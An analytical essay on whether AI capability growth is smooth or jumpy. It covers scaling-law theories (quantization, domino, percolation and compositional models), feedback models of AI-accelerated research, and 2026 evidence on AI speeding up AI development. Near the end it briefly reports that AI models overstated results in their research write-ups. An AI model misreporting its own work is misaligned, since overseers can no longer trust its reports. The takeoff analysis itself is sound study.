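Michaud and his co-authors turned this idea into a theory of scaling laws. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a long list of indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge. They call these quanta, after the discrete packets of energy in Max Planck's physics. The theory makes three assumptions:

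1. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which the quanta help to predict text follow a power law.

In symbols, the *k*th skill helps with a fraction

*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(*a*+1)) / *Z*

of all tokens, where *a* is a positive constant and *Z* is the number that makes the fractions add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the token from *b* to *c*. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then has a loss of

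*c* + (*b* − *c*) × (the sum of *p*ₖ over all *k* greater than *n*).

The sum is the share of the removable loss that remains. For large *n*, it is close to the area under the curve *k*^(−(*a*+1))/*Z* beyond *n*, which is *n*^(−*a*)/(*aZ*). The removable loss therefore falls as the power law *n*^(−*a*).

The next skill removes about *n*^(−(*a*+1))/*Z*. Dividing this by what remains gives *a*/*n*, so each new skill removes a smaller share of the remaining loss than the one before. When *a* is 1, the exact figures are:

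| Skills already learned | Removable loss still left | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 999 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The first skill would cause a large, sudden drop on a graph of the loss, while the thousandth would cause a drop too small to see. This explains why jumps are obvious in a network that learns only modular addition, where one skill accounts for all the removable loss, and hard to see in a language model that learns thousands of skills. The bump in the loss when induction heads form is consistent with this explanation, because copying from earlier text is useful very often and models learn it early.

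Language models appear to have a much smaller *a*, which makes the curve even smoother. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. With that value, even the first skill removes only about 8% of the removable loss, and the eleventh removes about 0.8% of what is left. Progress is also much slower, because halving the removable loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills, compared with twice as many when *a* is 1.

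Michaud and colleagues derive ordinary scaling laws from skills by adding assumptions about what limits learning. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to the network's total number of parameters, *N*, and the removable loss falls as *N*^(−*a*). If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples of it, rare skills need more data, and the loss falls as *D*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)), where *D* is the number of training examples. When *a* is 1, halving the removable loss takes twice the parameters or four times the data. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the theory predicts the same exponent for training steps as for data.

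### A dataset made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had designed to satisfy its assumptions. They combined 500 versions of the sparse parity puzzle described earlier. The answer to each version depended on its own set of three bits out of 100, and extra input bits identified the version. With *a* set to 0.4, the most common version made up about a third of the examples and appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

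The networks' behavior largely matched the theory. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each puzzle, and the average loss over all puzzles fell smoothly. Networks solved more puzzles when they were larger or had more training data, roughly in order of the puzzles' frequency. Each puzzle had a rough network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded, while the average loss followed an approximate power law.

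The experiment shows that a smooth scaling law can arise entirely from abrupt changes. It is not evidence that language has this structure, because the researchers built the separate skills and the power law into the data.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solved a simplified version of the same problem mathematically. Their model represents each skill's strength as the product of two weights, much like the earlier calculation with three multiplied strengths. Under gradient descent, the strength of a skill, as a fraction of its final value, is

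1 / (1 + (1/*s* − 1)*e*^(−*rt*)),

where *t* is the training time, *s* is the fraction at the start, and *r* is proportional to how often the skill appears. This is an S-curve, and rarer skills rise later and more slowly.

The researchers adjusted one number in the formula to match the jump when a real two-layer network learned a single skill. From that one measured jump, the formula predicted when similar networks would learn each of five skills during training. The researchers made comparable predictions for larger datasets and wider networks, and the predictions over training time also worked for a small transformer.

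The formula also implies that later skills overlap, which is a second reason for smooth totals. Suppose *a* is 1, every skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, and the first is half learned after one unit of time. The second is half learned after 4 units, the third after 9 and the *k*th after *k*². Each goes from 10% to 90% of its final strength between about 0.68 and 1.32 times its halfway point. The first skill is nearly complete before the second reaches 10%, so the two appear as separate steps. But by the time the thousandth is half learned, about 340 skills are between 10% and 90%.

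A smooth total can also come from gradual parts. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this kind of network with one that has a single layer and therefore no product of weights. In the single-layer network, each skill starts improving immediately and then levels off, following the curve 1 − *e*^(−*rt*). The sum of many such curves is also smooth. To find out which kind of learning produces a real model's loss curve, researchers have to separate the curve into the contributions of individual skills.

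### Taking a language model's loss apart

Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on about 10 million individual tokens across a range of Pythia models. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes.

Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics. They call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one skill, as some inherited diseases depend on one gene, and polygenic if it depends on several. If the theory is right, most tokens are polygenic. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because enough hidden skills could account for any gradual improvement. They also had only one training run at each model size, and acknowledge that some of the sharp drops in loss might be noise.

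They then tried to identify the skills by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and computing how changing each weight would affect the loss on each token. If the loss on two tokens depended on the weights in the same way, the model was probably using the same mechanism for both. They grouped the tokens on this basis and found many recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

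If the theory is correct, the sizes of these groups should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08, to match the scaling exponent of 0.083. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tried the method on their parity puzzles, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

This is weak support, because a slope of −1.24 with an error of 0.2 either way corresponds to an *a* of anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the removable loss takes about five times as many parameters if *a* is 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many if it is 0.04.

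### Larger tests

Researchers at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and their collaborators ran a stronger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They did more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They tracked the loss on individual tokens of held-out text, fitted an S-curve to each token's loss, and used the midpoint of the curve as the token's learning time.

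Tokens differed mainly in when their loss dropped, while the shape of the drop was similar. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and the learning times roughly followed a power law. In three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token tended to fall at about the same time. This makes it less likely that the drops are just noise, which was one of the doubts about the Pythia results.

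Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's own curve with an average one, shifted to that token's learning time. If *f*(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, and *g* is the average rate at which a token's loss falls before and after its learning time, the total loss should fall at time *t* at the rate

∫ *f*(τ) *g*(*t* − τ) dτ.

The calculated rate closely matched the actual rate. Similar calculations also worked across models trained on different amounts of data and across models of different sizes. The shape of the smooth curve therefore comes mainly from the spread of learning times.

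They also used the learning times to reweight training data. They estimated when a 290-million-parameter model would learn each token in a sample of text, then gave more weight to passages with many tokens it was expected to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When training continued from step 2,000 on this mixture, the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. The learning times therefore carry some information about what a model is ready to learn.

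The results support the averaging argument more strongly than the claim that skills are indivisible. Wang and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to each token, so they would find one main drop even if the model's predictions of that token improved in several stages. An S-curve can also be shallow, and they say they use it as a convenient summary and do not claim that learning follows it exactly. Tokens also don't correspond one-to-one with skills, since one skill can help predict millions of tokens and one token can require several skills.

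In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) address the problem of tokens that need several skills. Between two snapshots of a model, its weights move a short distance in a space with one dimension per weight. The researchers split this movement into directions and estimate how much each contributed to the change in loss on each example. To a first approximation, a direction's contribution is the distance moved along it multiplied by the slope of the loss in that direction. They then group examples whose loss changed at similar times because of movement in the same direction.

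They tried this on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, such as the units and the tens. Grouping them by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves did not show. The method also found interpretable groups in a language model trained on English.

Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that models go through many breakthroughs while the overall loss looks smooth. However, they date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a fairly gradual curve has such a moment. Their more convincing evidence is that the groups correspond to recognisable skills.

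### Are skills really discrete and independent?

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They accept that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler than supposing that most tokens depend on many hidden skills.

Rival theories explain the smooth curve without requiring the model to acquire any skill in a jump. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which occurs because a language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions. This part of the loss is inversely proportional to the model's width. Another part falls because successive layers average out one another's errors. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines discrete skills with gradual approximation of a smooth function, so the two kinds of explanation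 may both be partly right.

Whether learning looks sudden can also depend on whether researchers examine the whole network or its parts. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite of the averaging effect. In controlled experiments, many attention heads gradually developed the behaviour of induction heads, and their contributions largely added together, yet the network's overall performance changed sharply. A skill that appears suddenly may therefore be made up of parts that developed gradually.

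The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as separate contributions that add up, and notes that the groups researchers find after training often do not correspond to interpretable skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from snapshots of language models that the models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others might be more realistic.

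### Exponents the model gets wrong

Even on the parity puzzles, the quantization model's numerical predictions were only roughly right. With *a* at 0.4, the loss should have fallen as a power law in training steps with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Networks learned rare puzzles sooner than the theory predicts.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace this error to the assumption that networks learn all their skills in parallel, each at a speed set by how often it appears in training. They trained a network on two parity puzzles, one appearing ten times as often as the other. On that assumption, the rarer puzzle should have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

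They attribute it to the training method. Plain gradient descent takes larger steps when the slope is steeper, so a rare skill with a weak signal improves slowly throughout. Modern methods such as Adam partly standardise step size. While the network is learning a common skill, that skill's signal largely determines the direction of each step. Once the network has learned the skill, the signal fades and nearly the full step can go towards learning the next one.

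In the extreme case, the domino model, a network learns skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time. The loss then falls as *S*^(−*a*), where *S* is the number of training steps, instead of *S*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)) as in the quantization model. DeepMind's Chinchilla language models allow a rough comparison. Their exponent for model size, *a*, was about 0.34, so the exponent for training steps should be about 0.25 under the quantization model and 0.34 under the domino model. DeepMind originally reported 0.28, but a later reanalysis of the same data found 0.37, which fits the domino model better. On the parity puzzles, the best training settings gave exponents between the two predictions.

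Both models also fail if *a* is zero, which would make a skill's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequencies roughly are. In this case, they predict that larger networks would not improve at all. Liu and colleagues instead get an exponent of about 0.34 from a third model, in which skills share the same weights and can help or hinder one another.

These errors matter less for the averaging argument than for the theory of scaling laws. Suppose a network does learn its skills strictly one at a time, and the loss falls in proportion to progress on the current skill. The loss curve then consists of straight segments, each less steep than the last. With *a* equal to 1, the slope falls by three-quarters between the first skill and the second, but by only 0.2% between the thousandth and the one after it. As in the original model, only the early bends would be visible.

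Two 2026 papers build on the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* derives a scaling law from it in which both a model's size and the amount of distinct text limit how many skills the model can learn, since rereading the same text supplies no new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* uses the quantization model to explain why a network design that can perform more kinds of computation also learns more efficiently. Both papers start from the assumption that skills are discrete, so their success is at best indirect evidence for it.

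### Consequences for the takeoff arguments

The training of large models could be full of small jumps and their total could still be smooth. People who expect steady progress in AI and people who expect a sudden leap can therefore both accept that networks acquire individual skills abruptly. Since both views predict these small jumps equally well, their existence alone is not evidence for a sudden leap.

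Anyone who predicts a large jump in the total by analogy needs to explain why one skill would matter far more than its place in this sequence suggests, or why a great many skills would appear at the same time.

A particular ability can still improve abruptly even when the overall loss falls smoothly. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 0.7% to 90%, but the average loss falls by only 0.000005, which is too little to see on a graph. A skill's effect on the average loss depends on how often it helps to predict text, which may have little to do with how useful or dangerous the skill is.

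Michaud and colleagues point out that performance on a task should improve gradually if the task draws on skills that models learn at many different points, and sharply if it depends on one skill or on several that models learn at about the same point.

They also suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. In the simplest version of their theory, with *a* at 0.083, a skill that is ten times rarer requires about eight times as many parameters or ten times as much data. But this method works only for skills that developers can name and count in advance, and its forecasts will be wrong where the theory is wrong about how quickly networks learn rare skills.

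The commenter who made the averaging argument in 2021 still thought that a fast takeoff with little warning was possible. One reason was that designing better AI might be a fairly narrow task, and progress on it could be much more uneven than progress across the whole economy. Averaging over thousands of other abilities would not smooth out a jump in that one.

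## When could small jumps add up to a large one?

According to the averaging argument, the total stays smooth if no skill matters far more than the rest, skills arrive independently, their contributions simply add up, and progress does not speed up further progress. In the model that Nam and colleagues solved, skills are independent by design, because each training example tests only one skill. Outside such models, any of these conditions could fail.

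### Unequal weights

The economist Xavier Gabaix studied a similar problem. A modern economy has millions of firms, so the good and bad luck of individual firms might seem certain to cancel out. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that it does not cancel if a few firms are very large. If firms fluctuate independently and each by a typical percentage σ, the whole economy fluctuates by

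σ × √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …),

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the firms' shares of total output. With 10,000 equal firms, each share is 0.0001 and the square root is 0.01, so the total fluctuates by 1% as much as a single firm. The result is very different if the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third a third of the size, and so on, which is roughly how firm sizes are distributed in the United States.

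| Number of parts | Fluctuation of the total, equal parts | Fluctuation of the total, size inversely proportional to rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of one part's | 25% of one part's |
| 10,000 | 1% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

Having a hundred times as many parts makes the total ten times smoother if the parts are equal in size, but barely smoother if they are very unequal. Gabaix put the typical yearly fluctuation of an American firm's productivity at 12%, and the square root of the sum of firms' squared sales-to-GDP ratios at 5.3% for 2008. Multiplying the two gives a fluctuation of 0.63% for the economy, compared with 0.012% for an economy of a million equal firms. Gabaix also found that the separate fluctuations of the 100 largest firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in American output growth.

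The formula also covers skills that a system learns once and keeps. Suppose a system learns 10,000 skills at independent, random times, and is halfway through. If all the skills are equally valuable, those it has learned will typically make up 50% of the total value, give or take half a percentage point. If a skill's value is inversely proportional to its rank, the typical deviation from 50% is 6.5 points, and the most valuable skill alone is worth about 10% of the total. Value has to fall off much faster for one skill to be worth more than all the others together. If it is inversely proportional to the square of the rank, the top skill is worth 61% of the total.

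Small networks usually learn the skills that are useful most often first, as in the quantization model, so the largest drops in loss come early in training. A large jump late in training would require a skill that is rare in the training data but extremely valuable in use. Experiments on small networks can't show whether such a skill exists, because the researchers choose how much each skill counts.

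The most plausible candidate is the ability to design better AI, which the 2021 commenter named. But AI research includes writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try, and a system may be good at one of these long before the others. Its overall research ability would then depend on several skills and how they depend on one another.

### Skills that unlock other skills

Even weak links between skills can defeat averaging. If *N* equal parts each fluctuate by σ, and every pair has a correlation of *c*, the average fluctuates by

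σ × √(1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*c*).

With 10,000 independent parts, the fluctuation is 1% of σ. A correlation of 0.01 between the parts raises it to 10%, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 32%. Adding more parts can't reduce it below √*c* times σ, where *c* is the correlation.

Liu and colleagues show how one skill can depend on others in a small network. They gave a two-layer network strings of 32 bits and had it answer whether the number of ones was odd in the first two bits, in the next two, and in all four together. The third answer follows easily from the first two. The network began to improve rapidly on the third question just after it had mastered the other two.

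The four-bit question is also harder, which could have explained the delay. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced it with a question about four unrelated bits. The network took much longer to learn that one, so it must have been using the two easier answers to learn the original question.

A chain of dependent skills does not by itself produce an avalanche. In the domino model, each skill starts when the previous one is complete, and the network still learns one skill per unit of time. An avalanche would require one skill to unlock many others that the network then learned at the same time. But in the equations that Liu and colleagues use for less strictly ordered skills, all the skills compete for the same training signal, and their learning rates add up to no more than a fixed maximum. If a new skill unlocks ten others, the network can learn them together, but each one more slowly.

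This limit depends on the skills sharing the same weights. Liu and colleagues calculate that a network with a separate part for each skill could learn *n* skills in a time proportional to √*n* instead of *n*. If an ordinary network takes one unit of time per skill, it learns 100 skills one by one over 100 units. The divided network takes about 10 units to learn each skill but learns them all in parallel, so it completes none until about 10 units have passed, then all 100 together. Progress on each skill is steady, so a partial-credit score would show no jump. The calculation also assumes that somebody knows how to divide the task into skills, and Liu and colleagues say nobody knows how to do this for a complex task.

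### Percolation

Several abilities can also improve together when a model learns something they all need. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve sharply at once and the model has just learned some structure in the data that those tasks all rely on.

They tested the idea with an artificial language that had a grammar and rules about which words make sense together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a transformer on a fresh batch of sentences at every step to write a sentence from nothing, put scrambled words in order, and write a sentence containing given words.

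The transformer learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to always doing so. Soon afterwards, it also improved suddenly on the scrambled and given-word tasks. The losses on these tasks fell as well, so coarse scoring did not create the jump.

Last, the transformer learned which properties suit which nouns. The language had 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes, and no realistic amount of text would include every valid pair. If the transformer had only remembered the pairs it had seen, it could have scored at most about 20%, but it scored 30% to 35%, so it must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

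Lubana and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered links join into a connected whole. Suppose the training text mentions a man walking, a lawyer walking and a stoic man. "Walking" links "man" and "lawyer", so a model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. When there are few links, they form small, separate clusters that support few inferences. Once there are about √(*EK*) random links between *E* nouns and *K* properties, a large cluster starts to form.

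Each class in the experiment had 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is √162,000, or about 400 links, so the model needs to see only a quarter of one per cent of the pairs. The standard equations for random links give the share of pairs joined through the large cluster (they are exact only for very large numbers of nouns and properties):

| Links seen | Multiple of the threshold | Share of pairs joined |
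|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0% |
| 440 | 1.1 | 2% |
| 600 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 800 | 2 | 33% |
| 1,200 | 3 | 49% |

At the threshold, the large cluster starts to grow continuously from nothing, which physicists call a second-order transition. The share of pairs that are connected rises slowly at first and then steeply. A forecaster who extrapolated from below the threshold would miss the rise entirely, but one who kept measuring would see the share reach 2% before it reached 18%.

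The theory also predicts that if the number of properties quadruples, the threshold doubles, and so should the number of training steps before the model starts to generalise. Lubana and colleagues found that the ability to match nouns with descriptions followed this rule, but the ability to unscramble descriptive sentences did not. The number of steps before the model started to unscramble sentences grew as the 1.5th power of the number of properties, so quadrupling the properties multiplied it by eight. The researchers have no explanation for this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of nouns.

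This experiment is better evidence for a general leap than grokking is, because several tasks improved together. It resembles the situation Soares describes, in which many problems share the same lessons about how to think accurately. But all the tasks used one small language, and the researchers had built in the structure they shared. Large models learn the known counterparts of that structure, grammar and copying, early in training. A takeoff by this route would need some further structure that most valuable tasks rely on and that frontier models still lack. Frontier models already do many valuable tasks well, so any such structure can't be essential to those tasks.

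### Tasks that need every part to work

Some abilities combine by multiplying rather than adding. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to draw shapes. The training images showed only some combinations of shape, colour and size, and the researchers then tested the models on the missing ones.

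The models learned combinations close to the training images first. A small blue triangle differed in two ways from anything in training, and the ability to draw it appeared suddenly, at around the 40th epoch. Each image's score was the product of the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. When separate scores for each property were added instead, progress looked smooth. The models had learned shape and size fairly early, but the combined score stayed low until they learned colour.

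One weak ability can cause most attempts at a task to fail. Suppose a task needs ten independent abilities, nine of them 99% reliable and one only 10% reliable. The chance of success is 0.99⁹ × 0.1, or about 9%. Raising the weak ability to 99% raises the chance of success to about 90%. If the same weak ability limits thousands of tasks, they all improve together, as in the version of the sharp left turn where one missing skill holds back many others.

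Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for the case where no single ability is the bottleneck. If a model has a probability *p* of learning each ability at every step and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all *n* by step *t* is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, the results are:

| Abilities needed | Step when the chance reaches 10% | Step when it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
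| 1 | 10 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 682 |
| 1,000 | 604 | 911 |

When a task combines more abilities, the rise in performance takes slightly more steps, going from about 219 to about 307. Okawa and colleagues describe learning as sharper in these cases, but it looks sharper because the wait before the rise grows so much. Each tenfold increase in the number of abilities adds only about 230 steps, so a model that has just become able to combine ten abilities will soon be able to combine 100. Okawa and colleagues predict an "explosion of capabilities" if training continues for long enough, but they caution that results from such simplified experiments do not transfer directly to large models.

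Reliability compounds in the same way over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *q* and one failure ruins the task, a system can complete tasks of up to ln 0.5 / ln *q* steps at least half the time.

| Reliability per step | Longest task completed half the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 90% |

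A small improvement in the success rate per step, from 99% to 99.9%, removes nine-tenths of the errors and makes the feasible task ten times as long. A 1,000-step project goes from practically impossible to having a fair chance of success. As with all-or-nothing scoring, the underlying change is no faster than before. If the error rate halves every year, this improvement takes 3.3 years, and the feasible length doubles each year, which is also a smooth trend.

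The total would jump only if many valuable tasks were about equally long, or if something suddenly cut the error rate on all of them. A system that learned to catch and fix 90% of its own mistakes would go from 69 steps to 693 at once. The experiments with coloured shapes do not show how suddenly a large model could learn this. But real mistakes are often not independent. If a task fails because the system can't do one step at all, making the other steps more reliable doesn't help.

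### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback can produce a fast takeoff with no jump anywhere. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let *C* be the total amount of research done so far and *A* the efficiency of the software, and suppose that

*A* = *C*^*r*.

Each doubling of the research total *C* produces *r* doublings of software efficiency *A*, so the exponent *r* measures the returns to research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research proceeds at a rate proportional to *A*. The research total therefore grows at a rate proportional to *C*^*r*, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to *C*^(*r* − 1).

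If *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as research accumulates, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the pool of researchers grows, and progress slows. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year:

| Returns to research, *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
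|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 weeks | 4.4 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. The calculation includes no grokking and no invention that is much better than the last. The curve is smooth throughout, but when *r* is 2, it is extremely steep by the end.

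Gaps between releases could make this smooth curve look like a jump from outside the company. In the bottom row, software efficiency doubles about five times in the last six months before the tenth doubling. If a developer released one model at the start of those six months and the next at the end, the second would have about 32 times the software efficiency of the first, though the company would have had many intermediate versions internally.

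Acceleration is harder to achieve when researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, because doubling their number may not double the speed of research. If doubling their number raises the speed by a factor of 2^λ, the condition for acceleration becomes *r*λ > 1. With *r* at 1.5 and λ at 0.5, the product is 0.75, and progress slows down.

The other complication is work that AI can't do quickly. If research steps have to be done in sequence and AI does a share *f* of the work instantly, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Progress could seem disappointing for years and then accelerate sharply as the last few tasks are automated. Experiments that need long training runs may be the last to be automated, because even a very clever system has to wait for the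 run to finish.

Davidson's model includes both complications, along with growth in investment and hardware. Astral Codex Ten quotes Davidson's rough calculation of how fast the feedback might be. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that ideas will be 100 times harder to find by the time AI reaches human level, which raises this to 4 million. But the computers that trained such an AI could also run about 100 million copies of it, which would do that much research in about two weeks. Davidson allows about a month.

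The calculation assumes that 100 million copies can work in parallel without waiting for chips or training runs. In Davidson's full model, a strong enough limit on either kind of speed-up removes the acceleration, and so do the model's "conservative" settings. According to Astral Codex Ten, limits that strong do not match what economists have observed elsewhere, though 100 million researchers without bodies would be an unusual workforce.

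Experiments on small networks provide almost no evidence about *r*, because *r* describes how progress in a research field responds to effort. The relevant evidence comes from AI companies.

### Evidence from 2026

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to a faster launch schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. A general remark in an interview is weak evidence of acceleration. If each advance takes more research than the last, a laboratory may need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its pace. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster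 progress, since each can be a smaller step.

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. By that estimate, the pace without such help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

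These figures are uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it found most informative had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't check the central estimate.

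METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. But a single doubling of the pace does not show that returns (*r*) exceed 1, because better tools could double the speed of research once without causing further acceleration. To estimate *r*, researchers would need to see how the pace responds as the tools keep improving, and how long that response lasts.

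Models have done less well on tests of original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. In the early results, none of the models came close to matching it.

In a summary of the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. They contrast this with evidence that AI can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and optimise a given measure. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. This could slow research down, because people have to check the results.

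A test based on one human invention can't settle how close AI is to automating research, but it does suggest that AI is much better at coding than at finding new ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of the company's own use of coding agents, also reports that the agents' performance remains uneven. If finding ideas takes up a fifth of the work and AI can't help with it, no amount of automated coding can make research more than five times as fast. An AI that became good at finding ideas would lift this limit, and so would have an unusually large effect.

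### What the two sides accept

People who expect an abrupt takeoff rely on several of these routes. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile is about feedback, as is the exception Soares made for self-rewriting systems in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. Soares also stressed new designs there, which are a case of one invention mattering far more than others. His later argument about shared lessons is closest to percolation. Neither writer relies much on compounding reliability.

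Their critics agree that AI can speed up its own development. This feedback is the core of Davidson's model, and Christiano expects world output eventually to double in a single year. But they dispute that feedback requires or implies a leap by one system, because AI that is only moderately good at research should already be speeding up the work. Grace's test also allows any of these routes, provided that one finished system ends up far better than the one before.

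The main disagreement is over whether a single discovery could outweigh nearly everything before it. Davidson considered an imaginary history in which evolution selected animals for speed, produced cheetahs and falcons, and then happened to produce humans, who built rockets. The jump would then have come in the trait evolution was selecting for, so Christiano's reply about chimpanzees would not apply. Davidson granted that this made a sudden new technique somewhat more likely, but thought it weak evidence, partly because nobody has observed such a history. He added that evolution would be a much better analogy if AI research consisted of "one massive gradient descent training run". The same objection applies to arguments from grokking, which occurs within a single training run.

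Feedback and a sudden discovery could also occur together. Astral Codex Ten points out that if AI research is eventually going to produce a great leap, gradual improvements made by AI systems will bring it sooner. A period of smooth acceleration would therefore not rule out a later leap.

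## Has frontier AI progressed in jumps?

Frontier AI has improved very quickly since 2019, and the pace has increased, but no general-purpose system has come close to being ten years ahead of the trend. The best-documented jump in a single ability was about seven months ahead of the trend.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts surveyed the history of technology to find out how often progress jumps ahead of its trend. Partway through the survey, it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and considered them rare. The finished survey, which Katja Grace reported in 2020, covered 37 trends and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend.

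Three of the ten were very large structures: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. Four were faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight and the intercontinental missile. The others were the Paris Gun of 1918, whose shells went higher than any earlier man-made object, the first nuclear weapons, and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

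The structures were jumps because someone decided to build one far bigger than usual. Most of the other jumps came from a new method, such as sending messages by cable instead of by ship, or using fission instead of chemical explosives. Nearly all of them were in a narrow measure, and some had little practical value at first; the 1858 cable, for example, failed within weeks. Ten events in 37 trends overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after people had suggested them as likely examples.

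A jump in a narrow measure matters more if a broad measure jumps too. AI Impacts argues that if AI suddenly gained an ability that could revolutionise the economy, some measure people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should also jump. It would also expect more jumps around human-level AI if recent progress included at least one substantial discontinuity in a measure people had already been trying to improve.

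### Time horizons

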